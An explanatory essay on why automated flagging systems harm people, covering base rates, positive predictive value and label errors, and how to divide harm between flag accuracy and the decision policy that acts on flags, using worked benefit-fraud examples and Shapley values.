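# How much harm comes from wrong flags and how much from the decisions an AI system makes on them

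## How a flag turns into a harm

Many automated systems that screen people, files or events work in two stages. The first checks a large number of cases, such as benefit claims, number plates on passing cars or messages to a chatbot, and flags the ones that look like what the operator wants to find. The second acts on the flags, for example when a police officer stops the car, a welfare agency suspends the payment or a company closes the account. In some systems a person handles the second stage, and in others software does.

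When someone is harmed, the fault may lie in the flag or in the decision based on it. The flag may have been wrong because the camera misread the plate, or because the owner recovered the car months ago and nobody took it off the list of stolen vehicles. Or the flag may have been about as reliable as flags of that kind get, and the mistake was treating it as proof. The first problem calls for a better detector or cleaner records and the second for a more careful rule, so it matters how much of the harm comes from each.

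### From a population to an action

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, break the process into steps. An institution holds some information about a person. A model turns the information into a score, and the system sorts people by score, most simply by putting everyone above a threshold into a "high-risk" group. A decision follows, then an outcome. The institution's policy sets which cases go through the system, what actions staff can take, and how much weight they should give the score. In a hospital, the score might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score above the threshold pages a nurse, who decides whether to see the patient now, and only this last step directly affects the patient.

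The stages also affect each other. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed warning tool. Its reported AUC, the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, was above 0.80. When outside researchers checked the tool, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it. Staff grew tired of the alerts and stopped trusting them, and staff who ignore alerts will miss the correct ones too.

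A *true target* is a case that really has the property the system looks for, such as a fraudulent claim or a stolen car. A *flag* is the first stage's output marking a case as a likely target. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of true targets among all the cases screened. *Sensitivity* is the share of true targets that the first stage flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. An *identification error* is a wrong flag or a missed target, whether the detector or the records behind it caused the mistake. A *label error* is a mistake in the record or judgement treated as the truth about a case, for instance when an investigator records an honest claim as fraud. Label errors also distort any measurement that relies on the labels.

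The *decision policy* is the rule that turns a flag into an action. It might suspend every flagged payment, or it might include a *verification step*, a check by a person or against a second data source before the action. Computer security researchers have long treated this rule as a separate design problem. Intrusion-detection systems raise an alarm when a user behaves like an attacker, but attackers are a tiny share of users, so acting on every alarm is costly. Ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes leaving the detector unchanged and calculating how long to wait before acting on a signal. In the paper's simulations, a simple version of this waiting rule did better than several commonly used rules on the same alarms.

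Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt wherever the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output, because someone who always agrees with the machine will not catch its errors.

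Harm can arise at several points in this chain. The detector may flag a non-target and the policy may act on the flag, or the detector may miss a true target and the fraud or theft continues. A verification step stops some of the wrongful actions, but it takes staff time, and a reviewer may wrongly clear a true target that the detector had caught.

### What a flag is worth

Whoever has to act on a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. That figure is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), also called precision: the share of flags that are true targets. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short note for doctors, give the formula, which is Bayes' rule applied to a test:

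PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are targets and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are non-targets and get flagged, so it covers every flagged case.

If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% screens 100,000 cases at a prevalence of 1%, it flags 900 of the 1,000 true targets and 1,980 of the 99,000 non-targets. Of the 2,880 flags, 900 are right, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 31%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 true targets and 1,800 of the 90,000 non-targets, and the PPV is 83%.

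| Prevalence | True flags | Missed targets | False flags | PPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 97.2% |

The number of false flags hardly changes as targets become rarer. It cannot exceed 2,000, which is 2% of everyone screened, and at a prevalence of 1% it is already almost that high. There are many false flags because the detector screens a great many non-targets and sometimes errs. Rarer targets mean fewer true flags among the false ones, so the common claim that rarity causes a flood of false alarms isn't quite right.

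The number of false flags depends on how many people the system screens. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. Because any 15 matches are enough, an innocent person has about a 0.0226% chance of being flagged, so a city of a million innocent people yields about 226 false flags. If that city also held ten real targets and the system caught them all, about one flag in 24 would be correct.

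So the base rate changes how likely a flag is to be right, and therefore which actions it can justify. At 10% prevalence, five flags in six are right, and an agency might defend freezing a payment while it investigates. At 1%, more than two in three of the people whose payments it froze would have done nothing wrong. Asking for a missing document could be reasonable at either prevalence. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of methods for tracing AI-generated images and video, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tie the choice of action to the uncertainty of the assessment and the consequences of a mistake. A detector score good enough to decide which videos to review first may be, in their words, "far too weak for a public accusation".

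These shifts occur whenever someone moves a detector from one population to another. Altman and Bland give the example of a liver scan that had a PPV of 0.88 in a study where three quarters of the patients had an abnormality; if only a quarter did, its PPV would be 0.45. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on software that detects AI-written text, describes a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its PPV is about 16% when one essay in a hundred is AI-written and 95% when half are.

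### Rare targets, detector errors and bad records

The detector, the records and the rarity of targets can each contribute to a wrong flag. These causes are easy to confuse because an auditor sees only the wrong flag.

How rare targets are depends on the population screened. That rarity is no one's mistake, but choosing whom to screen is a decision. Doctors deal with rarity by testing people with symptoms, who are more likely to have the disease. Dividing a detector's sensitivity by its false-positive rate gives a measure of its quality that does not depend on how rare targets are. Altman and Bland call this the likelihood ratio, and it is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a case is a target. For the detector in the worked example, the ratio is 45.

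The likelihood ratio helps distinguish a good detector working where errors are rare from a poor detector. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check reference lists for false citations. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 4.0% when 2% of the references are false, so about 24 flags in 25 are mistaken. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2, meaning that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a false reference as a real one. A detector with a ratio of 45 would have a PPV of about 48% at the same prevalence. Rarity makes the task hard, but most of the gap between 4% and a useful PPV comes from the detector.

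When a detector's target is rare, its false-positive rate is usually the thing to improve. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limited intrusion detection more than missed attacks did. The chapter *Fairness and Fallacy* gives numbers for a medical test with 98% specificity at 10% prevalence. Raising the sensitivity from 87% to 95% lowers the share of positives that are wrong from 17% to 16%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% as well lowers it to about 1%.

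The false-positive rate also depends on who is tested, so it is less fixed than it looks in the formula. The same chapter describes a 1985 laboratory study of police officers trained to recognise drug use, who were right in 98.7% of the cases where they judged someone intoxicated. The volunteers were healthy men between 18 and 35, and the researchers had excluded anyone who had trouble passing a sobriety test while sober. People who have that trouble are the ones an officer at the roadside is most likely to accuse wrongly.

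How far a detector is to blame for wrong flags can be a matter of judgement. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. The article concludes that the software "wasn't broken", which is partly fair. The false-positive rate was about 1.4%, and with so few wanted people in the crowd, 93% of the flags were wrong. But a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 170 false flags, so the detector, or the threshold the police chose for it, was also part of the cause.

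Bad records can cause a wrong flag even when the detector compares correctly. Suppose that 500 of the 1,980 false flags in the worked example came from out-of-date entries. A detector that made no false matches of its own would still raise those 500, and with 900 true flags its PPV would be only 64%. Record errors can also defeat verification, because a reviewer who looks the person up in the same database will find the same wrong entry and confirm the flag. The check has to use a source that does not share the error.

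In 2025 the Trump administration extended SAVE, a US government system for checking citizenship, to everyone on the voter rolls, partly by drawing on Social Security records. The government conceded in a fact sheet, quoted in ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026), that SAVE might fail to confirm the citizenship of people whom those records do not list as citizens. It told states to take further steps before removing anyone whom the system had not confirmed. A federal court in Washington nonetheless found in summer 2026 that some states were removing citizens on the basis of inaccurate information, and it blocked the expanded system. In September the Supreme Court allowed its use, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The wrong flags came at least partly from the records. The court's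 finding, as ABC News reports it, does not establish whether those states skipped the further steps or took them and still removed citizens, so it is unclear whether the removals came from the records too.

### Why one accuracy figure hides all this

Operators and vendors often quote overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. In the table above, accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.2% as prevalence rises from 0.1% to 10%, even though the flags become far more trustworthy, with the PPV rising from 4% to 83%. At 1% prevalence, a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

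Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common targets and non-targets are. Eisenberg points out in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking* that it always lies between the two, and exactly midway when half the cases are targets. When targets are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how often the system correctly leaves non-targets alone. A test set made up half of targets is misleading because targets are much more common in it than in use. The detector in the worked example would score 94% accuracy and a PPV of 98% on such a set, but its PPV in use would be 31%. An accuracy of 97.9% also can't be used to tell whether the 1,980 false flags came from misreadings or from stale entries.

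Other headline figures have similar gaps. Validation studies of the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report AUC but rarely the PPV at the threshold in use, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). Readers don't reliably work out the PPV themselves. *Fairness and Fallacy* recounts an experiment in which researchers asked 61 doctors how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, when the test's false-positive rate is 5%. The answer is about 2%. Fourteen doctors got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

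Accuracy also leaves out the second stage. Measuring only the final action doesn't show which stage failed, because a wrong action can follow from a wrong reading or a correct one. To tell these apart, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested AI models that choose the next step for a software agent, asking each model factual questions about the situation as well as what to do next. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. They note that this does not prove that the decision alone was at fault, since the questions may have missed a fact that mattered.

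The same difficulty arises with the 2,880 flags. If the agency suspends every flagged payment, 1,980 people who did nothing wrong go without money. Correct flags would prevent this, and so would a phone call before each suspension, provided the call settled whether the person had done anything wrong. Either repair would remove all of the harm, so blaming each stage for whatever its repair would prevent counts the same harm twice. How much of the harm, then, comes from the flags, and how much from the policy that acted on them?

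## Dividing one total of harm between identification and policy

Dividing the harm requires first adding it up, which means assigning a value to each kind of mistake. Suppose the agency in the worked example rates the harm of suspending an honest claimant's payment at 10 and the harm of missing a fraudulent claim at 20. The unit could be hundreds of euros, or points that a panel agreed on. These values are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, such as how much harm a month without rent money does, but any rule for acting on flags implies some trade-off of this kind.

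### What acting on a flag costs

At present the agency suspends every flagged payment. Its 1,980 wrongful suspensions cause a loss of 19,800 and its 100 missed frauds cause a loss of 2,000, for a total of 21,800. If it ignored every flag, it would miss all 1,000 frauds and lose 20,000, so under its present rule the agency would be better off without the detector.

The reason is that the flags are slightly too unreliable to act on. If a flag has a probability p of being right, suspending the payment costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, and ignoring the flag costs 20 × p. The two are equal when p is one third. That is the *break-even PPV*, and in general:

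break-even PPV = cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of a missed target)

At 1% prevalence, the detector's PPV of 31% is just below the break-even PPV for suspension, which depends on how much harm is assigned to each outcome. If a wrongful suspension were assigned a harm of only 5, the break-even PPV would fall to one fifth, and suspending on every flag would do less harm than ignoring them all. A mild action, such as asking for a document, has a low break-even PPV because it does little damage when the flag is wrong.

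The agency could also check before it acts. Suppose a phone call costs 1 per flag, clears 80% of the false flags, and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones. The calls cost 2,880, and the 396 remaining false flags cost 3,960. The 145 fraudulent claims that get through, 100 that the detector missed and 45 that the callers cleared, cost 2,900. The total is 9,740, less than half of what the agency loses now. Of the flags that remain after the calls, 68% are right, which is well above break-even.

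Suppose the system flagged each fraud once and nothing else. Suspending at once would then cause no harm. Calling first would cause 1,000 in harm from the calls and 1,000 from the 50 frauds that the callers cleared by mistake.

| Policy | Loss with the present flags | Loss with perfect flags |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend on every flag | 21,800 | 0 |
| Call first, then suspend | 9,740 | 2,000 |
| Ignore every flag | 20,000 | 20,000 |

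### An identity that adds up exactly

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, divides a total like this one into three parts. A software agent that sorts out payment problems can lose money through its own choice, or because the infrastructure dropped or delayed a message it needed. Sharma compares the actual world with one in which every message arrived properly. An auditor of a flagging system can similarly compare the flags the agency received with those that an error-free detector and error-free records would have produced.

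Write L(policy, world) for the loss that a policy produces in a world. The *actual* policy is the one the agency used. The *reference* policy is the best one available to someone who has only the information the system had. The world is either *now*, with the flags as they were, or *repaired*, with identification put right. Then:

L(actual, now) = [L(actual, now) − L(actual, repaired)] + [L(actual, repaired) − L(reference, repaired)] + L(reference, repaired)

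The identification term, in the first bracket, is the loss that disappears when the auditor corrects the flags and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy term is the difference in loss between the actual policy and the reference policy when the flags are correct. The remainder is the loss that the reference policy still produces with perfect flags.

The terms sum exactly to L(actual, now) because L(actual, repaired) and L(reference, repaired) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Sharma checked the identity on 3,852 simulated episodes, and it held in all of them. Sharma gives no confidence interval because the identity is algebraic.

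The shares can add up exactly to the total harm and still be wrong, because the auditor has to estimate L(actual, repaired), the loss the actual policy would have caused with corrected flags, by running that policy again on those flags. Sharma's simulated policies always do the same thing in the same situation, so a rerun differs from the original only in the message that Sharma repaired. A caseworker or a language model may decide differently the second time on an identical file. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces the failures of language-model agents by rerunning them, points out that rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every chance event after it, so a step that had nothing to do with the failure can appear to matter.

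Sharma worries that people tend to blame the agent for any loss left unexplained, which is a reason to account for the whole total. A method that can vary only the agent's decisions cannot identify any other cause, so it will attribute a lost message to whichever decision followed. Similarly, a benefits office review that checks only whether each caseworker handled the file properly, and not whether the flag should have been there, can find only caseworker errors.

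In the worked example, with calling first as the reference policy, the identification term is 21,800 − 0 = 21,800. The policy term is 0 − 2,000 = −2,000, and the remainder is 2,000.

The policy term is negative because, with perfect flags, a phone call has no errors to catch, so the actual policy of suspending at once does less harm than the reference policy of calling first. The identification term can also be negative. One of Sharma's policies shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and faults helped it on the whole because a lost message sometimes kept it from shipping an order it shouldn't have. For this reason, Sharma does not call the terms shares. In the figures above, identification caused 100% of the harm and policy caused −9%, and these percentages can't be read as parts of a whole.

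### Why the order of repair matters

The algebra also works if the auditor starts with the policy, giving the agency the phone calls without repairing the flags. The loss then falls from 21,800 to 9,740, so the policy term is 12,060. Repairing the flags next lowers the loss from 9,740 to 2,000, so the identification term is 7,740. The remainder is still 2,000.

| | Identification | Policy | Remainder | Total |
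|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags repaired first | 21,800 | −2,000 | 2,000 | 21,800 |
| Policy repaired first | 7,740 | 12,060 | 2,000 | 21,800 |
| Average of the two | 14,770 | 5,030 | 2,000 | 21,800 |

The same facts, harm values and reference policy therefore support two opposite findings. In one, the agency's rule is slightly beneficial, and in the other it accounts for more than half of the harm. The findings differ because the two repairs overlap. The phone calls prevent 1,584 wrongful suspensions, valued at 15,840, and perfect flags would prevent those same suspensions, so the reduction in harm is credited to whichever repair is counted first.

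The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for people to divide what they have earned together. Each contributor receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could join, which for two contributors means two orders.

The usual defence of averaging over the orders with equal weights is that Shapley's rule is the only one with four particular properties. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which traces a disaster in a group of AI agents back to single actions, states them for risk. First, the parts sum to the total. Second, contributors that have the same effect in every combination receive the same amount. Third, a contributor that never changes the outcome receives nothing. Fourth, an auditor who divides the harm from each wrongful suspension separately and adds up the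 results gets the same answer as one who divides the total. In that study the total is the risk beyond a baseline in which experts have replaced every action with a safe one. The experts' idea of a safe action serves the same purpose as the reference policy here.

No action by the agency would save the average, 14,770. Perfect flags would save 21,800 if the agency got them now, and 7,740 if it had already introduced the phone calls. A manager deciding what to fix next should use the figure for the repair being considered, given what is already in place. The average is for dividing a bill, for instance between a vendor that supplied the detector and an agency that wrote the rule.

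### False-flag harm as a product

The overlap has a simple source, which a formula from a quite different field makes visible. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a system that checks the chemical facts in a language model's answers against databases. When a fact fails the check, the system gives the model the database value and has it write the answer again. This usually helps, but now and then the flag was wrong, the original answer was right, and the rewriting spoils it. Their accounting for that damage comes to:

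harm from false flags = flags × (1 − PPV) × chance that acting damages a sound case

Flags × (1 − PPV) is the number of false flags, and the last factor is the share of them that cause harm. With the exact PPV of 0.3125, the benefits agency makes 2,880 × 0.6875 × 1 = 1,980 wrongful suspensions if it suspends at once. If it calls first, the last factor falls to 0.2 and the total falls to 396.

The detector and the records determine the first two factors, and the policy determines the third. Setting any factor to zero eliminates all the harm. Unlike a sum, a product has no separate part for each factor, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. Dividing the harm by order of repair is one such convention, and using the Shapley average is another.

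The formula covers only false flags. In the full identity, Polat and colleagues also count errors that survive, because the checker missed them or because the rewriting failed to correct them. If e₀ is the error rate before checking, r the share of wrong answers that get flagged, s the share of those that the rewriting corrects, φ the false-positive rate and ρ the chance that rewriting breaks a correct answer, then the error rate afterwards is:

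e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r × s) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

For molecular formulas, the starting error rate was 22%, the checker caught 82% of the errors, and rewriting repaired 97% of the caught errors. Without the small term for broken answers, the formula predicts an error rate of 4.5%, and the researchers observed about 4%.

An alternative detector in the same study asked the model the same question several times and flagged answers that varied. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), it flagged 94% of one model's answers, including 94% of the correct ones, and its PPV was 28%. Such a detector does harm through its false flags unless the action they trigger is nearly harmless. On physical constants, the two strongest models had every answer right before checking, so e₀ was zero and checking could only add errors. Each model lost a few correct answers, and every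 loss began with a false flag. The researchers then found that the reference value for one constant followed an outdated convention, and when they corrected it, these losses disappeared. The label error had caused the false flags, and the policy of rewriting every flagged answer had turned correct answers into wrong ones.

### When either cause would have been enough

A wrongful suspension needs both a false flag and a rule that acts on it without a check. Some harms have the opposite structure.

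Suppose a camera misreads the plate of a grey hatchback as that of a stolen car, on a morning when the police have ordered patrols to stop every grey hatchback in the district. Officers, who have no way to check a plate at the roadside, stop the car and handcuff the innocent driver, a harm of 10. The harm would still have been 10 if the camera had read the plate correctly, because the order covered the car, or if the police had cancelled the order, because the misread plate was enough to get the car stopped. This is *overdetermined harm*, because either cause would have been enough alone.

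| | Nothing repaired | Only the flag repaired | Only the policy repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flag, and a rule with no check | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread plate, and an order to stop all grey hatchbacks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An auditor who repairs one stage at a time, and credits each with the harm its repair prevents, finds 20 units of harm in the benefits case and none in the police case. The real figure is 10 in both. The Shapley value assigns 5 units to each stage in both cases, an even split that *Causal Agent Replay* also reports for a failure with shared responsibility. But the even split does not show that the agency can repair whichever stage is cheaper, while the police have to repair both. To decide what to fix, Sharma therefore recommends looking instead for the smallest set of repairs that together remove the loss.

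Courts have long faced this problem. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) starts from the standard example of two people who carelessly light separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the *but-for test*, the ordinary legal test for causation, a person caused a harm only if it would not have happened without what they did. Here the other fire would have burned the house down anyway, so neither person counts as a cause and the owner gets no compensation.

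Lawyers have proposed a replacement called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts an act as a cause if some group of acts would have been enough to produce the harm, but not without that act. Each fire counts as a cause because it would have been enough on its own. Ferey and Dehez point out that this amounts to looking at what a party adds to smaller groups as well as to the whole group, so a party can add nothing to the whole group and still have contributed. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* contrasts NESS with the Shapley value. NESS gives a yes or no, based on whether there is a scenario in which the party's contribution equals the entire injury, while the Shapley value gives an amount by averaging the party's contribution over all the scenarios.

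Another of Ferey and Dehez's examples applies well to flags. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, one of them 50 units and the others 30 each, and 75 units kill the fish. The firm that poured 50 is indispensable, because the other two poured only 60 between them. Its 50 units would not kill the fish alone, but they would with the 30 from either of the other firms.

Now think of an honest benefit claim with two things wrong on the identification side. The detector misread a document, and a stale record listed the claimant as having left the country. Either would have raised a flag, and the agency suspends on any flag. The policy is in the position of the big polluter. The but-for test blames the policy alone, since correcting either the misreading or the record would have left the flag in place. The Shapley value gives the policy two thirds of the harm and the misreading and the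 stale record one sixth each. (In four of the six possible orders the policy arrives after at least one of the others, and the harm begins with it. In the other two it arrives first, and the harm begins with whichever error comes next.)

If the auditor treats the misreading and the stale record as a single contributor called "identification", there are two contributors again, and the policy's share drops from two thirds to a half even though no fact about the case has changed. Someone who wants a particular answer could get much of the way there by choosing how finely to divide identification, so the list of contributors has to be settled before the shares are calculated.

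The plain Shapley value also ignores time. It gives equal weight to the order in which the policy comes first, although in any real system the flag precedes the decision. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study harms in which one party acts after another. They show that a weighted Shapley value matches the procedure in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, which apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights could reflect a judgement about blame, for example if a vendor had concealed its detector's error rate. The equal average contains no such judgement, so 14,770 and 5,030 don't measure guilt, and two parties can each be fully to blame for the same suspension.

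### Whose mistake is a false flag?

People tend to explain the agency's 1,980 wrongful suspensions in one of two ways. Some blame the detector, because it flagged honest people, the agency responded as anyone would to a fraud alert, and accurate alerts would have hurt nobody. Others say that acting on a flag known to be wrong two times in three is a policy error, whatever caused the flag. They argue that everyone knows detectors make mistakes, and that working out how many is part of using one.

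Repairing the flags first always favours an agency that suspends on every flag. That rule does no harm when the flags are perfect, so its policy term can't be above zero, whatever the reference policy and however recklessly the agency acted on the flags it really had. The identity is sound, but in that order the policy term measures how well the policy would have handled good information, while the people who blame the agency are complaining about how it handled bad information.

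Repairing the policy first leaves the dispute open, and then the choice of reference policy decides it.

| Reference policy | Its loss with the present flags | Loss charged to the agency's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend on every flag | 21,800 | 0 |
| Ignore every flag | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| Call first, then suspend | 9,740 | 12,060 |
| Call first, then a second independent check of the survivors | 8,678 | 13,122 |

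If the agency had no better option than suspending on every flag, its policy did no harm and the detector's critics are right. If it could only suspend or ignore, its policy accounts for 1,800 of the harm, about 8% of the total. If it could have made a call, the figure is 12,060, or 55%. The last row assumes that the second check has the same cost and error rates as the call and that its errors are independent of the call's. Sharma acknowledges that the reference is a choice and that a stronger one would attribute more loss to every policy studied.

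*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard that an auditor could fairly apply to people who receive recommendations from an AI system. Researchers have usually defined appropriate reliance with hindsight, as following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. By that definition, every suspension based on a false flag is the caseworker's fault. Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the AI and the person are each right, and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Following a wrong recommendation counts against the person only if that decision-maker would have rejected it.

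The standard gives sensible answers when prevalence changes. At 10% prevalence, the same detector raises 1,800 false flags and misses 1,000 frauds, so suspending on every flag causes a total harm of 38,000. Calling first would cause 43,400, because most flags are now right and the callers would clear 450 real frauds. Suspending at once is then the best available rule, so the policy term is zero and the harm to the 1,800 honest people counts as identification harm. At 1% prevalence, the same rule causes 12,060 more harm than the best available rule. An agency that wrote its rule for a pilot on high-risk claims would therefore create a policy error if it kept the rule when it began screening everyone.

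Guo and colleagues also divide the policy's part in two, because someone may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. To separate these, they calculate the best score that a rational decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The gap between that score and the best score possible without this constraint is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the constrained score and the person's real score is the loss from failing to tell good recommendations from bad. A stricter rule helps an office that suspends too many people, but an office that suspends the right number and chooses the wrong people needs better information in the file.

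Deciding whose information the reference policy should assume is harder. A caseworker who sees only the word "flagged" on a screen may have no better option than to suspend. The agency that wrote the rule could have estimated the PPV from the detector's error rates and a rough idea of how common fraud is, and it could have paid for calls. The two therefore need different reference policies, and an audit that uses one for both will either excuse the agency or blame the caseworker for calls the agency didn't fund. Calling first is a fair reference for an agency that had telephones and staff, because the agency could decide to call without the new information the call would provide.

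The 2,000 left over in every split so far comes from phone calls to check flags that are already perfect, which no sensible agency would make. These calls appear because the auditor holds the reference policy fixed. If the auditor instead picks the best rule for each world, the reference is to call first with the current flags and to suspend at once when the flags are perfect. The remainder then drops to zero, and the Shapley average becomes 15,770 for identification and 6,030 for policy. Either method is valid. A fixed reference is easier to explain and run, and it suits a detector that will improve only a little. Picking the best rule for each world makes more sense when the detector will improve enough to make the calls pointless.

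### When the harm is a gap between groups

Some complaints are about who gets hurt, so the quantity to divide is a difference between groups. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the part of that difference that already exists in a score from the part that appears when someone turns the score into a decision.

In their example, a company uses hiring software for the first time. When people made the decisions, they hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. The software learns these rates accurately and gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means all of the men and none of the women. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The score, which contains no error, accounts for 2 of those points, and the cutoff adds the other 98.

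Plecko and Bareinboim measure the cutoff's effect on each person with the *margin complement*, which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. For a man in the example it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for a woman it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. Each decision equals the score plus the margin complement, so the gap in decisions equals the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements. The cutoff can also shrink a gap. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.9, both groups would clear the 0.5 cutoff, so the 30-point gap in scores would produce no gap in decisions, and the cutoff's part would be −30 points.

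They then split each part by how group membership has its effect: directly, through intermediate facts such as education, or through background factors that are only correlated with it. With the best possible score, the gap in the score along each route equals the gap in the real outcome along that route, so the rest of the gap in decisions comes from the cutoff. A worse score adds its own distortion, so the gap along each route has three parts: one that already existed in the recorded outcomes, one due to faulty prediction and one due to the decision rule. The result depends on having the right causal diagram, with no hidden factor that affects both group membership and outcome, and on trustworthy recorded outcomes. If the managers who hired 49% and 51% were discriminating, their discrimination caused the two-point gap that is counted as already existing.

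Plecko and Bareinboim tried the method on court data from Broward County, Florida, where a tool predicts whether people will reoffend. Race had no significant direct effect on whether people reoffended, but it did have one on the tool's score, which is a fault in identification. The policy choice to apply a cutoff at 50% then changed the racial gap along every causal route.

Plecko and Bareinboim see a gap in American discrimination law. The law lets an employer use a factor that disadvantages one group if the business needs it, but doesn't settle whether this also permits the extra disparity that a cutoff creates. They suggest that regulators choose between two standards. Under *weak* business necessity, a difference in real outcomes may carry through to the decisions, but the cutoff must not add to it. Under *strong* business necessity, the extra disparity is allowed too.

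Their division counts the cutoff as part of the decision. In many flagging systems it is part of identification instead, because the vendor sets the cutoff and the operator sees only the flag. If the hiring company had bought a tool that displayed "suitable" or "unsuitable" but not the scores, an auditor who split the harm at the flag would attribute all 100 points to identification, and the company's only mistake would have been trusting the label.

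## What wrong labels do to the figures when targets are rare

The division of harm in the benefits example assumed that the auditor knew which of the 2,880 flags were false. In practice, an auditor learns this from *labels*, such as a line in a register or a caseworker's finding on a closed file. Detectors also depend on labels. Developers fit them to labelled past cases, and some detectors only compare each new case with a list, so a detector and its auditor can make the same error.

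### Four ways for a label to be wrong

A label may be out of date, as when a recovered car is still on the list of stolen vehicles. A person or a program may misread a correct record. A reviewer may have all the right facts and misjudge them. Or an office may enter an outcome by default, for instance by writing to claimants and recording everyone who doesn't reply as ineligible, even though some of them have just moved house.

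A second reviewer working independently will catch most misreadings and misjudgements, but not a stale entry in a register that both reviewers use. A default entry gives a second reviewer no judgement to check, because nobody made one, so someone has to contact the person.

An auditor can easily mistake a bad label for a detector error. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and compared its answers with a field that employers fill in. According to that field, the model had wrongly flagged about 300 postings. An audit of the text showed that 86% of those postings did offer remote work, so the error was in the employers' field.

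### A perfect detector that appears to miss half its targets

Suppose that reviewers examine all 100,000 claims in the worked example, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and correctly identify 90% of the frauds and 99% of the honest claims. They therefore label 900 frauds and 990 honest claims as fraudulent, so more than half of the 1,890 fraud labels are wrong.

A detector that never errs flags exactly the 1,000 frauds. Of these, 900 carry a positive label, so its measured precision is 90%. But the labels mark 1,890 cases as fraud, and the detector flagged only 900 of them, so its measured recall (also called sensitivity) is 48%.

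Wrong labels lower measured recall more when targets are rarer. At 10% prevalence, the same reviewers would label 9,000 frauds correctly and 900 honest claims wrongly, and the perfect detector's measured recall would be 91%. At 0.1% prevalence, it would be 8%. Its measured precision would be 90% in both cases, because it depends only on how often reviewers recognise a real fraud.

The detector in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, but its measured performance depends on which cases the reviewers mislabel.

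| Detector and reviewers | True PPV | Measured PPV | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 90% | 100% | 48% |
| Worked-example detector, reviewers err independently of it | 31% | 29% | 90% | 44% |
| Worked-example detector, reviewers share its errors | 31% | 63% | 90% | 95% |

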